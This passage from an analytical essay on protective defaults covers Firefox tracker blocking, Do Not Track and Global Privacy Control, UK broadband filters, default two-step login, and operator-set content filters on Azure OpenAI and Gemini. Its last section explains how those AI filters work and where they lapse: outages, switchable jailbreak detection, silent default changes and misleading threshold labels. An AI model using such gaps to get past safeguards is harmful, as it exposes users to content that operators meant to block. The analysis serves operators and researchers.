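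With those corrections, the default's effect on coverage looks larger than Mozilla's announcement implied. Perhaps 1% or 2% of users had the built-in protection when they had to find it themselves, and nearly everyone had it once it was on by default. That is a larger increase than in the Sacramento electricity experiment. Actual protection increased less, because many users already had an ad blocker and gained little from the change.

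### Why Focus users are a poor comparison group

Focus and desktop Firefox have the same maker and use the same company's list of trackers, and for several years they had opposite defaults. Comparing them is still a poor natural experiment, because people have to seek out and install Focus, and they usually do so for more privacy. In a sense, installing Focus is itself a way of opting in to a safeguard.

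The browsers also differ in much more than the default. Focus runs only on phones and tablets, and it erases cookies and browsing history at the end of a session. If Focus users saw fewer targeted adverts, the erasing might be as much the cause as the blocking. Many people also use Focus alongside another browser, for searches they would rather not keep. The iPhone version has a menu item for opening the current page in regular Firefox, so a person who runs into a broken page can move it there and leave the blocking on. Even if few Focus users turned the blocking off, that would therefore be weak evidence of how ordinary Firefox users would react to the same default.

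A fair test has to assign the setting at random within one browser. In September 2017 Mozilla planned a three-week test of this kind, described in its *Pref Flip Study*. Mozilla would turn on Tracking Protection for half of the new users in the study and leave it off for the other half, in the American English and German versions of Firefox. New users are a good group for this because they aren't already used to a different setting.

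### The 2017 breakage study

Mozilla worried mainly that a protective default would break websites and drive people away. To find out how serious this problem was, its staff studied more than 19,000 volunteers in the summer of 2017. They reported the results in a blog post, *Improving privacy without breaking the web*, and in slides titled *Can we improve privacy without breaking the web?* (Savory, Crouch and colleagues, 2017).

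The researchers divided the volunteers into nine groups of at least 2,100. The control group's browsers didn't change. Another group had Tracking Protection on in ordinary windows. Three had different restrictions on third-party cookies, and in one, Firefox gave other companies less information about which page a request came from. The last three had stronger, more experimental protections. One of these groups had a feature that resists fingerprinting, and the other two had different versions of a feature that keeps each site's data separate. Everyone got a toolbar button to report whether a page was working or had a problem, and everyone could leave the study at any time.

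People with Tracking Protection reported slightly fewer problems than the control group, an average of 0.19 each compared with 0.21. The researchers had expected the opposite, so they read the comments. Control users complained of pages that were "laggy" or "slow", and the researchers concluded that trackers were causing many of the problems people noticed. That is plausible, given how much faster pages loaded in the earlier tests, but the gap is about 40 reports out of more than 400 per group and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that Tracking Protection didn't noticeably increase the number of problems.

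In the control group, 14% of members reported a problem even though their browser's privacy settings had not changed. One person said that Gmail had been very slow "since installation of this study". A company that changes a default for everyone and then counts complaints will therefore blame the new setting for many problems that already existed.

According to the blog post, between 5.7% and 9.7% of the people in each group disabled the study. The figures in the slides differ slightly, with 5.1% for the control group and 8.5% for one of the versions that kept sites' data apart, but the pattern is the same. People with Tracking Protection or any of the cookie restrictions left at about the same rate as the control group. Significantly more people left if they had the fingerprinting defence or the stricter separation of sites' data.

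Whether people disabled the study depended more on what broke than on how often something broke. Of the people who reported that they couldn't log in to a site, 82% went on to disable the study, as did 64% of those who reported a failed payment. Problems with email and search also led people to disable it. A protection could therefore cause few problems on average and still lose users if it broke features like these.

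The participants had all volunteered for a privacy study, so they may differ from ordinary users. They were probably more patient with broken pages, but they also had a button inviting them to report problems, which most people don't have. They knew that something in their browser might have changed and how to undo it. Someone who gets the same protection through an automatic update sees only that a page doesn't work, and may decide that Firefox is a bad browser. Mozilla measured how many people left the study, but acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many stopped using Firefox.

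### Choosing a weaker default

Despite these results, Mozilla made Tracking Protection available in ordinary windows only as an option. A year later, in its 2018 post, it gave two reasons for not turning the feature on by default. First, blocking requests could still break sites in confusing ways, and developers had a long list of bug reports about this. Second, Tracking Protection blocked every advert from any domain that also tracked people, and small websites that relied on outside advertising companies could not fix that.

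Mozilla also considered blocking only the trackers that slowed pages, but testing showed that the same tracker might load on one visit and not on the next, and Mozilla worried that websites would respond by loading their adverts before their content. So it settled on cookie blocking, which it could turn on for everyone without removing most adverts.

This traded effectiveness for coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking requests prevents 80% of a user's tracking and blocking cookies prevents 40%. If 1.2% of people opt in to request blocking, it prevents about 1% of all tracking, while cookie blocking that is on by default for everyone prevents 40%. Cookie blocking would be the better choice even if it were far less effective than this, as long as request blocking couldn't be the default.

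Some evidence suggests that a default can be too strong. Mozilla's *Pref-flip study of effect of fingerprinting protections on retention v2* records that blocking the original list of fingerprinters caused fewer people to keep using Firefox, and that Mozilla decided to test a shorter list. People who switch to another browser lose all of Firefox's protections. They also drop out of the statistics, so coverage among the remaining users could stay at nearly 100% while the number of protected people fell.

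In *Defining “Broken”*, Nisenoff, Borem and colleagues give the same reason for making Standard the default instead of Strict. In one of their examples, Strict made the interactive figures disappear from Georgia's daily COVID-19 report, although they were neither adverts nor trackers. Firefox warns people who select Strict that some sites may break.

They also surveyed 95 people who used blocking tools or browsers with blocking built in. Nearly all had run into broken pages, but few had used the tools' reporting features to tell the developers.

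That makes Mozilla's more recent figures hard to interpret. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* reports that site-compatibility reports fell from 1,100 in the first quarter of 2025 to a record low of 500. If most people never report a broken page, the real number of problems is much higher. The fall reflects fewer problems only if people were as willing to report them at the end of the year as at the beginning. Some of the improvement may also have come from blocking fewer trackers. Starting with version 142, Firefox may let certain trackers load on particular sites that need them to work. People in Strict mode can turn these exceptions off.

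### Advertisers, publishers and Mozilla's own income

Advertisers in Germany responded quickly to the September 2019 change. Industry sources put Firefox's share of users there at between 20% and 30%. Three weeks after the release, Digiday's *German publishers wrestle with Firefox’s latest anti-tracking changes* reported, citing the online advert marketplace Index Exchange, that advertisers were bidding on Firefox users almost 40% less often and that the average price of an advert shown in Firefox had dropped by 15% to 25%. Publishers reported revenue falling by up to 15%. In Britain and the United States, where fewer people use Firefox, publishers saw almost no effect.

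Advertisers pay more for people they can recognise, so the sudden fall in bids suggests that the protection worked and they could no longer recognise many Firefox users. However, the numbers come from an industry with an interest in showing that privacy protections are expensive, and they compare Firefox only with itself a few weeks earlier.

Tracker blocking may lower advert prices less than industry reports suggest. *Taking the biscuit* (Duckworth, Myśliwski and Nesheim, 2023) examined the updates between 2017 and 2020 through which Apple's Safari gradually stopped advertisers from tracking its users. The study followed the spending of more than a thousand advertisers and compared the prices that the same campaigns paid in Safari and Chrome before and after each update. Industry reports had claimed that adverts in Safari sold for 50% to 60% less than in Chrome, but the study found that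 the restrictions had lowered prices by only about 5% in open auctions, where the effect was greatest.

The German figures could still be right. Duckworth and colleagues measured what advertisers paid, and publishers might have received much less if the companies in between kept a larger share. Firefox also made its change for all users at once, while Apple's came in steps. But the German figures cover the first three weeks, before advertisers had much time to adjust, so they aren't a reliable measure of the default's lasting cost.

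Advertisers could adjust partly by moving their money to browsers where cookies still worked, and Digiday mentions buyers who were considering this. To the extent that they did, the change reduced tracking across the web by less than it reduced tracking of Firefox users.

Mozilla checked the effect on its revenue before the switch. Most of its income comes from search engines, including Google, which pay it a share of what they earn from searches made in Firefox. Mozilla's *Feature Revenue Impact study for Enhanced Tracking Protection* proposed an experiment of up to 180 days to help decide whether to release the feature. AdExchanger's *Firefox Is Running A Test…* reported that the test involved fewer than 5% of users. Mozilla declined to share results while the test was running, but it went ahead with the default, and AdExchanger reasonably inferred that the losses can't have been large.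 Advertising firms and publishers lost the most from blocked cookies, so Mozilla could afford to turn the protection on by default.

It is harder to establish whether Firefox users are better off. Mozilla's *Latest Firefox rolls out Enhanced Tracking Protection 2.0* reported in 2020 that Firefox had blocked 3.4 trillion tracking cookies since the default changed. The figure in the 2025 newsletter is more than a trillion blocked "tracking attempts", which may be a different measure. Like the number of messages that Pigeon's filter hides, these totals don't measure harm.

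### Focus, Klar and data sent to Mozilla

Mozilla also collects some data from its own users, and in Focus the default depends on the edition. In German-speaking countries the browser is called Firefox Klar, because Focus is also the name of a German news magazine. Both editions block trackers from first use. But Mozilla's *Change Anonymous Data Collection to opt-in for Klar* records that in 2017 developers turned off usage data collection in Klar unless users opted in. The change also covered existing users. Their setting would switch to off when they updated, and the developers planned to ask them to opt in.

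Focus and Klar still differ. According to Mozilla's current privacy notice, Focus sends a small daily message to help the company count its active users, but people can opt out. Klar sends the message only if people opt in. Protection from this kind of data collection is therefore default-on in Klar and opt-in in Focus.

Focus and Klar are nearly identical browsers with opposite defaults, but it is hard to use them to measure how many people change the setting. Klar's users live in different countries, and Germans have long been unusually concerned about privacy, so a difference between the two groups could have causes other than the default. Mozilla also can't count the Klar users who keep the protective default, because their browsers don't send the daily message.

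## Do Not Track, home internet filters and two-step login

Firefox blocks a tracker's cookie inside the browser, so it doesn't need the tracker's cooperation. Do Not Track, an older browser feature, added the line "DNT: 1" to every request the browser sent for a page, an advert or a script. Tracking stopped only if the company that received the request read the line and chose to comply, and the browser could not check whether it had.

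Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built the first version of Do Not Track in 2009 as a Firefox add-on. The US Federal Trade Commission called for such a system the following year, and within a few years all the major browsers offered one. Under the draft standard, a browser could send 1 to refuse tracking or 0 to accept it, and it sent nothing if the user had expressed no preference. Nearly every browser sent nothing by default, so the protection was opt-in.

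### Internet Explorer 10

In 2012 Microsoft turned the Do Not Track signal on by default. Internet Explorer 10 sent "DNT: 1" for anyone who accepted the "Express" settings while setting up the browser or Windows 8. Advertising companies objected that only the user should choose to send the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, had an agreement with the US government to honour Do Not Track, but it said this applied only if browsers left the signal off by default.

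Roy Fielding, who helped write the Do Not Track proposal, agreed with the advertisers on this point. He argued that the signal protects nobody unless the companies receiving it believe that a real person with a real preference set it. He changed Apache, then the most widely used web server software, to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10, but the change lasted only a month. Microsoft replied that people would prefer a browser that respected their privacy automatically.

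The objection has some force. Do Not Track worked only by informing companies of a person's preference, and a signal that every copy of a browser sends reveals very little about that preference. But the same is true of a missing signal. People who had never opened the settings menu hadn't agreed to tracking either, and the draft standard treated them as having no preference, yet advertisers tracked them anyway. The objection therefore supports asking every user to choose, rather than treating a missing signal as permission to track.

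The default also threatened advertisers' income. Honoring the signal would have cost them little if only a minority of people sent it, but could have cost them a good deal if every new Windows computer did. Compliance was voluntary, so companies had less reason to honor the signal as more people sent it.

Microsoft gave way in April 2015 and announced that Windows 10 would not turn the Do Not Track signal on automatically. Very few advertisers then started to comply, which suggests that the default had not been the main obstacle. EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote that year that advertising industry groups had "flatly refused" to respect the signal as an opt-out from data collection. Google offered the setting in Chrome but ignored it on its own websites. Microsoft's earlier decision to turn the signal on by default may have permanently damaged the negotiations, so the events after 2015 don't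 prove that an opt-in signal would have failed from the start.

The standards group working on Do Not Track closed in January 2019, citing too little use. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because trackers could use it to help fingerprint browsers. Firefox dropped it in February 2025. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the signal's failure to its dependence on self-regulation. Turning the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10 easily raised coverage, but the signal still had almost no effect because the companies receiving it didn't cooperate.

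### The same signal with a law behind it

In 2020, a coalition of publishers, browser makers and privacy groups announced Global Privacy Control, a successor to Do Not Track. It works in almost the same way. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, and scripts on a page can also read the setting. The main difference is that companies in some places have to obey it.

California has the strongest rules. Its Consumer Privacy Act lets people stop businesses from selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. A 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring an opt-out signal breaks this law, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking. Colorado and Connecticut have also taken enforcement action. Gilbert (2026) reports in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control* that more than half of the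 23 American states with comprehensive privacy laws require or recommend that companies respect such signals.

The right is narrower than the Do Not Track request. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) explain that California's law covers only businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. These businesses may still pass data to contractors that agree not to use it for their own purposes.

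California's regulator has dealt with some of the conflicts between defaults that Do Not Track left open. In one example from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), Noelle's account settings at an online shop allow it to sell her data by default, but her browser sends the opt-out signal. The shop must follow the signal. It may tell her about the conflict and ask for her consent, but if she doesn't give it, the shop must wait at least 12 months before asking again. If another customer sends the signal while logged in on one device and later logs in on a device that doesn't send it, the shop can't treat the missing signal as consent.

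The rule also bears on the dispute over Internet Explorer 10. It requires the browser to make clear, in its settings or in public disclosures, that using the signal opts people out, but it doesn't explicitly require the person to have switched the signal on. That seems to leave room for a default-on signal. However, a new state law on browsers, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, defines the signal as one that communicates "the consumer's choice", so whether a default counts may still be disputed.

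From January 1, 2027, that law requires every browser to include a setting for sending the signal. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) notes that the setting must be "configurable by a consumer" and easy for a reasonable person to find. The law therefore guarantees only an opt-in protection. Few Firefox users turned on Tracking Protection when it was an ordinary menu option, so an easy-to-find setting may not lead many more people to send the signal. But those who do may live well beyond California, since The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) expects the law to make it easier for people across the country to protect their data.

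Legal force has not yet made the signal very effective. Aziz and Wilson loaded pages from 7,896 popular websites on computers in California in late 2025, first without opting out and then with three kinds of opt-out. About 84.7% of the sites loaded something from a known advertiser when the browser didn't opt out, and 84.5% when it sent Global Privacy Control. This measure is blunt, because a site that dropped nine of its ten advertisers would still count. But they also found only slight decreases in the amount of advertising material loaded, including tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit.

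Part of the problem is how websites pass the choice along. The advertising industry records consent in its own coded strings, and 82.7% of the advertisers in the data never received one. Advertisers that the browser contacts directly should still receive the Global Privacy Control signal, so a missing string doesn't fully excuse them.

A test that only watches the browser can't show whether advertisers that still load their pixels have stopped selling the data they receive, but their bids suggest they haven't. Liu and colleagues, cited by Aziz and Wilson, found that in most cases advertisers bid about the same for Californians who had opted out as for those who hadn't. By contrast, when Firefox blocked tracking cookies in Germany, bids for Firefox users there fell within three weeks.

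*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* reports that compliance is improving slowly. On December 4, 2026, the California agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), opened formal consultation on proposed rules that would require businesses to honour the signal before loading trackers they use to sell or share data. If regulators enforce that requirement, a repeat of Aziz and Wilson's test should show a much larger drop.

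### Filters on British home broadband

A broadband company can apply a filter on its own network without asking websites to cooperate. In July 2013 the four largest British providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, agreed with the government to offer every new customer a family filter by the end of the year. The filter covers every device on a home connection and blocks categories such as pornography and self-harm.

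New customers saw what the government and the companies called an "unavoidable choice", but it wasn't strictly an active choice because "yes" was already ticked. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters* explains that a customer who just clicked "next" got the filter. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found very low take-up at three of the four companies in 2014, although most research on defaults would predict high take-up from this design. ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters* gives the figure for TalkTalk, which already offered its own filter before the agreement. The 2015 figures come from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015), which covers Ofcom's later report.

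| Provider | New customers with the filter, 2014 | New and existing customers with the filter, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |

The two columns cover different groups of people, so they don't show a trend. Virgin's 2014 figure is also hard to interpret, because ITPro reports that the company was offering the filter to only 35% of customers.

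Sky stands out in 2015 because it switched the filter on for existing customers who didn't reply to its emails, which it began sending that January. The other three companies also contacted existing customers about the filter, but left it off for households that ignored the message. The first time someone in a Sky household tried to open a blocked site, the account holder could change the settings or turn the filter off.

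In July, Sky (2015) reported that about 70% of the customers in this rollout had kept the product, which also blocks malware and fraudulent sites. When it had earlier emailed existing customers to ask if they wanted to turn it on, fewer than 5% responded. In December, Sky (2015) added that 62% of the customers it had contacted were using the parental controls, compared with 5% to 10% at providers that only asked. Because of this result, the company decided to switch the filter on automatically for all new customers in 2016.

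Sky's 62% is compatible with Ofcom's 30–40% because Sky counted only the customers it had contacted in the rollout, while Ofcom counted all of Sky's customers. Both figures are well above those of the other companies. Those companies' customers may have differed from Sky's, but Sky's own earlier email is a fairly good comparison, and the 62% is more than 60 points above the figure for that email.

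Customers' preferences are less clear. In *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, Open Rights Group interprets the low take-up of 2014 as opposition to controls on information. Sky thinks that people ignore pop-ups and emails, and that many would like a filter but forget to turn it on. Inattention can explain why existing customers didn't answer an email, but it can't easily explain why new customers in 2014 went without the filter, since they would have got it by paying no attention. Most of those who saw the box must have unticked it. The default therefore seems to have kept the filter on in many homes that would have refused it if asked.

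Many of these homes probably had no children. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Ofcom's figures didn't separate households with children from the rest. A couple without children might untick the box at sign-up, but if Sky turned the filter on later, they might not notice unless they visited a blocked site. Sky would count their home as protected even though no child lived there.

Coverage among parents is the more useful measure, and it rose much less. In Ofcom's surveys, the share of parents of 5- to 15-year-olds who used a network filter rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015. It had reached 37% by 2017, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017), and was around a third in the survey that ISPreview's *Over Half of UK Parents Aware of Network-Level ISP Content Filters* (2019) describes. These surveys will miss parents who have a filter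 without knowing it, which is more likely when a company turns it on for them. Among parents who didn't use one in 2015, about half said they preferred to talk to their children and use other supervision, and four in ten said they trusted their child to be sensible.

### Did children in filtered homes see less?

According to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures*, the government asked Ofcom to describe how the companies had introduced the filters, not to assess whether the filters worked. Two researchers at Oxford used surveys to try to find out whether they did.

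*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, by Przybylski and Nash, used Ofcom's 2015 interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. The children were asked about seven kinds of bad experience in the past year. In homes with a network filter, 24 of 108 children (22%) reported at least one, compared with 38 of 264 (14%) in homes without a filter. This is the opposite of what a filter is meant to achieve, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.066).

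Przybylski and Nash overstate the result for the combined measure when they describe this as convincing evidence that filters were not effective. For any bad experience, the data fitted "no effect" only 1.44 times better than "some effect", a ratio they class as equivocal. The evidence for no effect was stronger for most of the individual experiences, but a website filter was never likely to prevent several of these, such as somebody using the child's password or a stranger asking to be friends. Uncomfortable sexual content is the closest match to what the filters block, and only ten children in the comparison had seen any, five in each group.

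In their second paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash studied sexual material directly and with many more children. They began with a 2010 survey from 25 European countries, including Turkey, with usable answers from 13,176 pairs of children and carers. In homes where the carers used filtering, 16% of children had seen sexual images or videos in the past year, compared with 23% in other homes. At that rate, about 15 homes would need a filter to prevent one child from seeing any such material. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography.

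Przybylski and Nash had decided to count a filter as practically significant only if it protected at least one child for every ten homes. They borrowed this threshold from medicine, where treatments can be expensive or have side effects. A free filter that prevented nearly a third of exposure might be worth having even if it missed the threshold.

But the European comparison probably overstates the filters' effect. Parents of younger children use filters more, and younger children see less sexual material anyway. In the survey, 29% of 11-year-olds had a filter at home and 8% had seen sexual material, while among 16-year-olds the figures were 15% and 35%. If we assume equal numbers of children at each age, these age differences would produce a gap of about three points between filtered and unfiltered homes even if filters did nothing, which is nearly half of the seven-point gap.

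The second study in the paper is a better test of British filters. Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, again with a carer each. Nearly half of the carers used a filter from their broadband or mobile provider. In both filtered and unfiltered homes, 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months. With a sample this size, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the study can rule out the effect Przybylski and Nash hoped to find, but not a small one.

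One result went clearly against the filters, with 14% of teenagers in filtered homes having seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in other homes. It's hard to see how a filter could cause this. More likely, some parents turned on a filter after finding out what their child had been watching, or because they already had reason to worry. The same problem could hide a real benefit in either paper, because if the children at highest risk are the ones who get filters, they could look no better off than other children even when the filters work.

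Children can also avoid a home filter by using a friend's phone or another connection, or get past it at home with a proxy site or a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, 6% of 12- to 15-year-olds said they knew how to use a proxy or VPN, but only 1% said they had done so. Przybylski and Nash expected filters to work less well for children who knew how to disable them, but found no sign of that in the 2015 interviews.

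So Sky's default greatly increased coverage, but there is no good evidence that the filter worked well enough for the increase to matter. The surveys compare all filtered homes with all unfiltered ones, so they can't show what happened in the homes that had a filter only because Sky switched it on. Przybylski and Nash call for a randomised trial. Sky could have run one in 2015. It took about six months to switch on the filter for its existing customers, and if it had done so in random order, a survey of children partway through could have compared homes that already had the filter with homes still waiting for it.

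Any benefit from filters would have to outweigh the harm of blocking legitimate pages. Przybylski and Nash are particularly concerned about teenagers looking for information on sexual health or gender identity, who may have nobody at home to ask. None of these surveys measured how often filters blocked such pages.

### Automatic two-step login

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the owner's phone. A stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. The company that turns this protection on also runs the login page, so it can refuse entry itself without relying on advertisers or websites to respect the setting.

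People rarely turn on two-step login unprompted. Miller (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, recalls that fewer than 2% of monthly users had it when Microsoft first offered it to all its business customers.

Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step login in 2021. Fortune (2021) reported in October that the company planned to add 150 million accounts by the end of the year, and that from November 1 YouTube creators would need two-step login to reach their channels, which made it a locked protection for them. The following February, Kim (2022), a director of account security at Google, announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and required more than two million creators to use it. Kim reported "a 50% decrease in accounts being compromised among those users".

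The post's wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment, but the post doesn't describe the method. However, 9to5Google quotes Google as saying the decrease was "compared to those not enrolled", and SC Magazine also reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of two-step login. Attacks and Google's other defences may have changed over those months. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) notes that Google enrolled only accounts that were appropriately configured, so the sample wasn't random. Owners who keep their account details up to date may also choose better passwords. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* adds that the company didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised, so outsiders can't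 calculate how many break-ins the change prevented.

Microsoft made a similar change for organisations in October 2019, when it introduced "security defaults" for new tenants (the separate spaces that hold each business customer's users and settings). These defaults require two-step login when a sign-in seems to need it and turn off older login methods that can't support it. Administrators can switch the defaults off.

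Microsoft reported in an early post that it had enabled the defaults for more than 60,000 new tenants and that over 5,000 others had opted in. Only a few hundred, or around 1%, had opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, a feature that lets organisations write their own login rules. The opt-outs therefore reduced use of the defaults more than they reduced protection.

By May 2022 the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that these organisations experienced 80% less compromise than "the overall tenant population". That population includes the protected organisations, which makes the difference look smaller. If half of all tenants were protected, for example, a rate 80% below the overall average would be 89% below the rate among the other half.

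Other differences could make the protection look better than it is. Most of the protected tenants were created after October 2019, and newer organisations may be smaller, with fewer old accounts and fewer already stolen passwords. The figure also measures the whole package, so it doesn't show how much two-step login contributed apart from the ban on older login methods.

Weinert, who was Microsoft's director of identity security, also writes that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts don't have two-step login. That figure depends partly on how many accounts have it. If only 2% of accounts had two-step login and it did nothing, 98% of hacked accounts would still lack it. With that level of use, the 99.9% figure would mean that accounts with two-step login were hacked about a twentieth as often as the others, a reduction of 95% rather than 99.9%. If those users had chosen it themselves, some of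 that reduction would be due to their being more careful.

These are all company figures, and the companies had a reason to present their decisions as successes. Still, the defaults probably prevented many break-ins. The protection acts directly on a common method of attack, the reported reductions are large, and automatic enrolment reached people who had not sought it out, including some who may have needed it most. Weinert says that organisations without security staff are often the most vulnerable and have the most compromised accounts. If so, organisations protected only because of the default had more to gain than those that would have turned the protection on themselves, the reverse of the Sacramento electricity experiment.

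In June 2022 Microsoft began extending the defaults to older tenants, aiming to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators saw a prompt when they signed in and could accept the defaults, refuse them or postpone the decision for up to 14 days. Once the defaults were on, users had another 14 days to register a second proof of identity. Microsoft started with organisations that seemed a good fit, leaving out those that still relied on older login methods. This was a sensible way to avoid locking people out, but a low rate of complaints from the first group would be weak evidence of how the rest would cope. Neither Kim nor Weinert reports how many people lost access to their own accounts.

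## Content filters that developers can switch: Azure OpenAI and the Gemini API

An administrator who accepts Microsoft's security defaults decides for everyone in the organisation, and the developer of an AI product can similarly decide for all its users. Many AI products run on a model that another company trained and hosts. The developer or company that builds the product, called the operator, sends each user's prompt to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) and can often adjust the API's content filter. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and blocks those that score above a set threshold.

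The operator chooses this setting, and people who use the product can't change it and usually can't see it. A few lines of configuration can therefore determine how well millions of people are protected. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to models in this way, but each has a different default filter setting.

### One prompt through a filter

Suppose Pigeon adds an AI assistant and runs it on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. When a user sends a prompt, Microsoft runs it through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifiers rate the prompt in each category as safe, low, medium or high severity. If any rating reaches the threshold for its category, Pigeon gets an error instead of an answer and has to decide what to show the user.

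If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer and the classifiers rate that too. An answer that reaches the threshold normally comes back empty, with a code that identifies the filter as the reason. If Pigeon displays answers as the model writes them, the user may read the first part before the filter stops the rest. Some operators can also set the filter to annotate only, so it blocks nothing and Pigeon receives the full answer with its ratings.

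Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity content and "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers" as an example of medium, so a medium threshold allows the first and blocks the second. Its example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone struggling after a friend's suicide who asks for advice. The strictest setting would block that message, which would probably do more harm than good. Even the medium threshold could cause trouble for a history tutor. Microsoft counts violent terms in historical contexts as safe, but its definition of medium-severity violence includes references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it.

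The Gemini API, Google's equivalent service, rates how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may get a higher probability, though many people would find the second more violent. Such a filter can block a mild but unmistakable insult and let through something much worse that it rates as less likely to be unsafe. Google also sells Gemini through Google Cloud, its service for businesses, where the API by default scores both likelihood and severity and blocks an answer if either score reaches the threshold.

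In a worked example in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the operator tells the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium, and blocks it. The sample code uses the strictest threshold, but a medium threshold would also have blocked this answer. In another sample on the same page, the answer to the same prompt gets a harassment probability close to zero and goes through. The filter rates the model's answer, which can change between runs or models, so an operator learns little from testing a prompt once.

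Even when Azure's filter is on, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow, and the operator finds out only by checking the response for an error note. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. The filter might therefore protect Pigeon's users in Poland less effectively than its users in Germany, even with the same coverage.

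### Azure OpenAI: on by default and hard to remove

Azure OpenAI blocks content rated medium or high severity in any of the four categories unless the operator changes the threshold. Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* listed this default for text models in October 2024, and Microsoft still listed it in mid-2026.

Any operator can tighten the filter to also block low-severity content or loosen it to block only high-severity content. Operators need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or have it annotate content without blocking it. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described this rule in November 2024, and its *Configure content filters* repeated it in December 2025. On both dates, only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. Most developers can therefore change the default medium threshold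 but cannot stop the filter from blocking high-severity content.

Other Azure defaults have been less stable. In October 2024 the default threshold for image generation was low, which is stricter than the one for text. Microsoft's current page lists it as medium, but a page for its older portal still listed it as low in May 2026. By December 2025, detection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) was on by default, and any operator can turn it off. Detection of malicious instructions hidden in documents was then off by default.

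Operators can also weaken the protection by accident. If an operator assigns a guardrail (Microsoft's current name for a set of filter settings) to an agent, it completely replaces the guardrail on the agent's model, though the operator might assume that both apply. One Microsoft table also reverses the threshold labels. It calls "Low" "least restrictive" and "High" "most restrictive", but "High" flags only the most severe content, so anyone who relied on those labels to make a filter stricter would have made it weaker.

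### The Gemini API: from on to off

In July 2024 the Gemini API by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, though developers could choose another setting. Google told them that the default should work for most uses and that they should change it only if their application consistently required a different setting.

On September 24, 2024, Google released two updated Gemini 1.5 models with the filters off by default. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced this in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. They justified the change by saying that Google had improved the models' ability to follow instructions "while balancing safety", and that developers could now choose the configuration that best suited their product. They gave no figures on false blocks, harmful answers or how many developers had already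 been changing the setting. The software developer Willison called the new default "a welcome change" on his blog.

Some operators probably lost the filters without changing their code. Developers can request a model by a general name, and Google decides which version that name refers to. According to Google's release notes, the name "gemini-1.5-flash" began to refer to the updated version in November 2024. An app that used this name and had never set its own thresholds would have gone from filters on to filters off. The release notes mention the new models and the switch to the updated version, but not the new filter default.

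By November 2025, Google listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some", the old medium threshold, for all others. Elsewhere on the same page, Google still said the API blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe by default, so a developer using a newer model could reasonably have believed the filters were on.

As of late October 2026, the adjustable filters are "Off" by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. The first stable 2.5 models came out in June 2025, and Google has since shut down Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, so no Gemini model on the API now starts with these filters on. Google's stated reason is "the model's inherent safety". It still advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it, but following that advice now means leaving the filters off, not on as in 2024. The advice also fits poorly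 with Google's earlier argument that developers should work out the best configuration for themselves.

On Google Cloud, "Off" also returns no scores from the filter, while "Block none" lets every answer through but still returns the scores, so an operator can count how many answers look harmful and set its own rules. However, not every operator has access to "Block none".

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by built-in protections that nobody can disable. The change of default therefore affected harassment, hate speech, sexual content and less extreme dangerous content. Operators are more likely to have good reasons to allow such content, and Google gives the example of video game dialogue.

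### Amazon Bedrock: nothing until the developer attaches it

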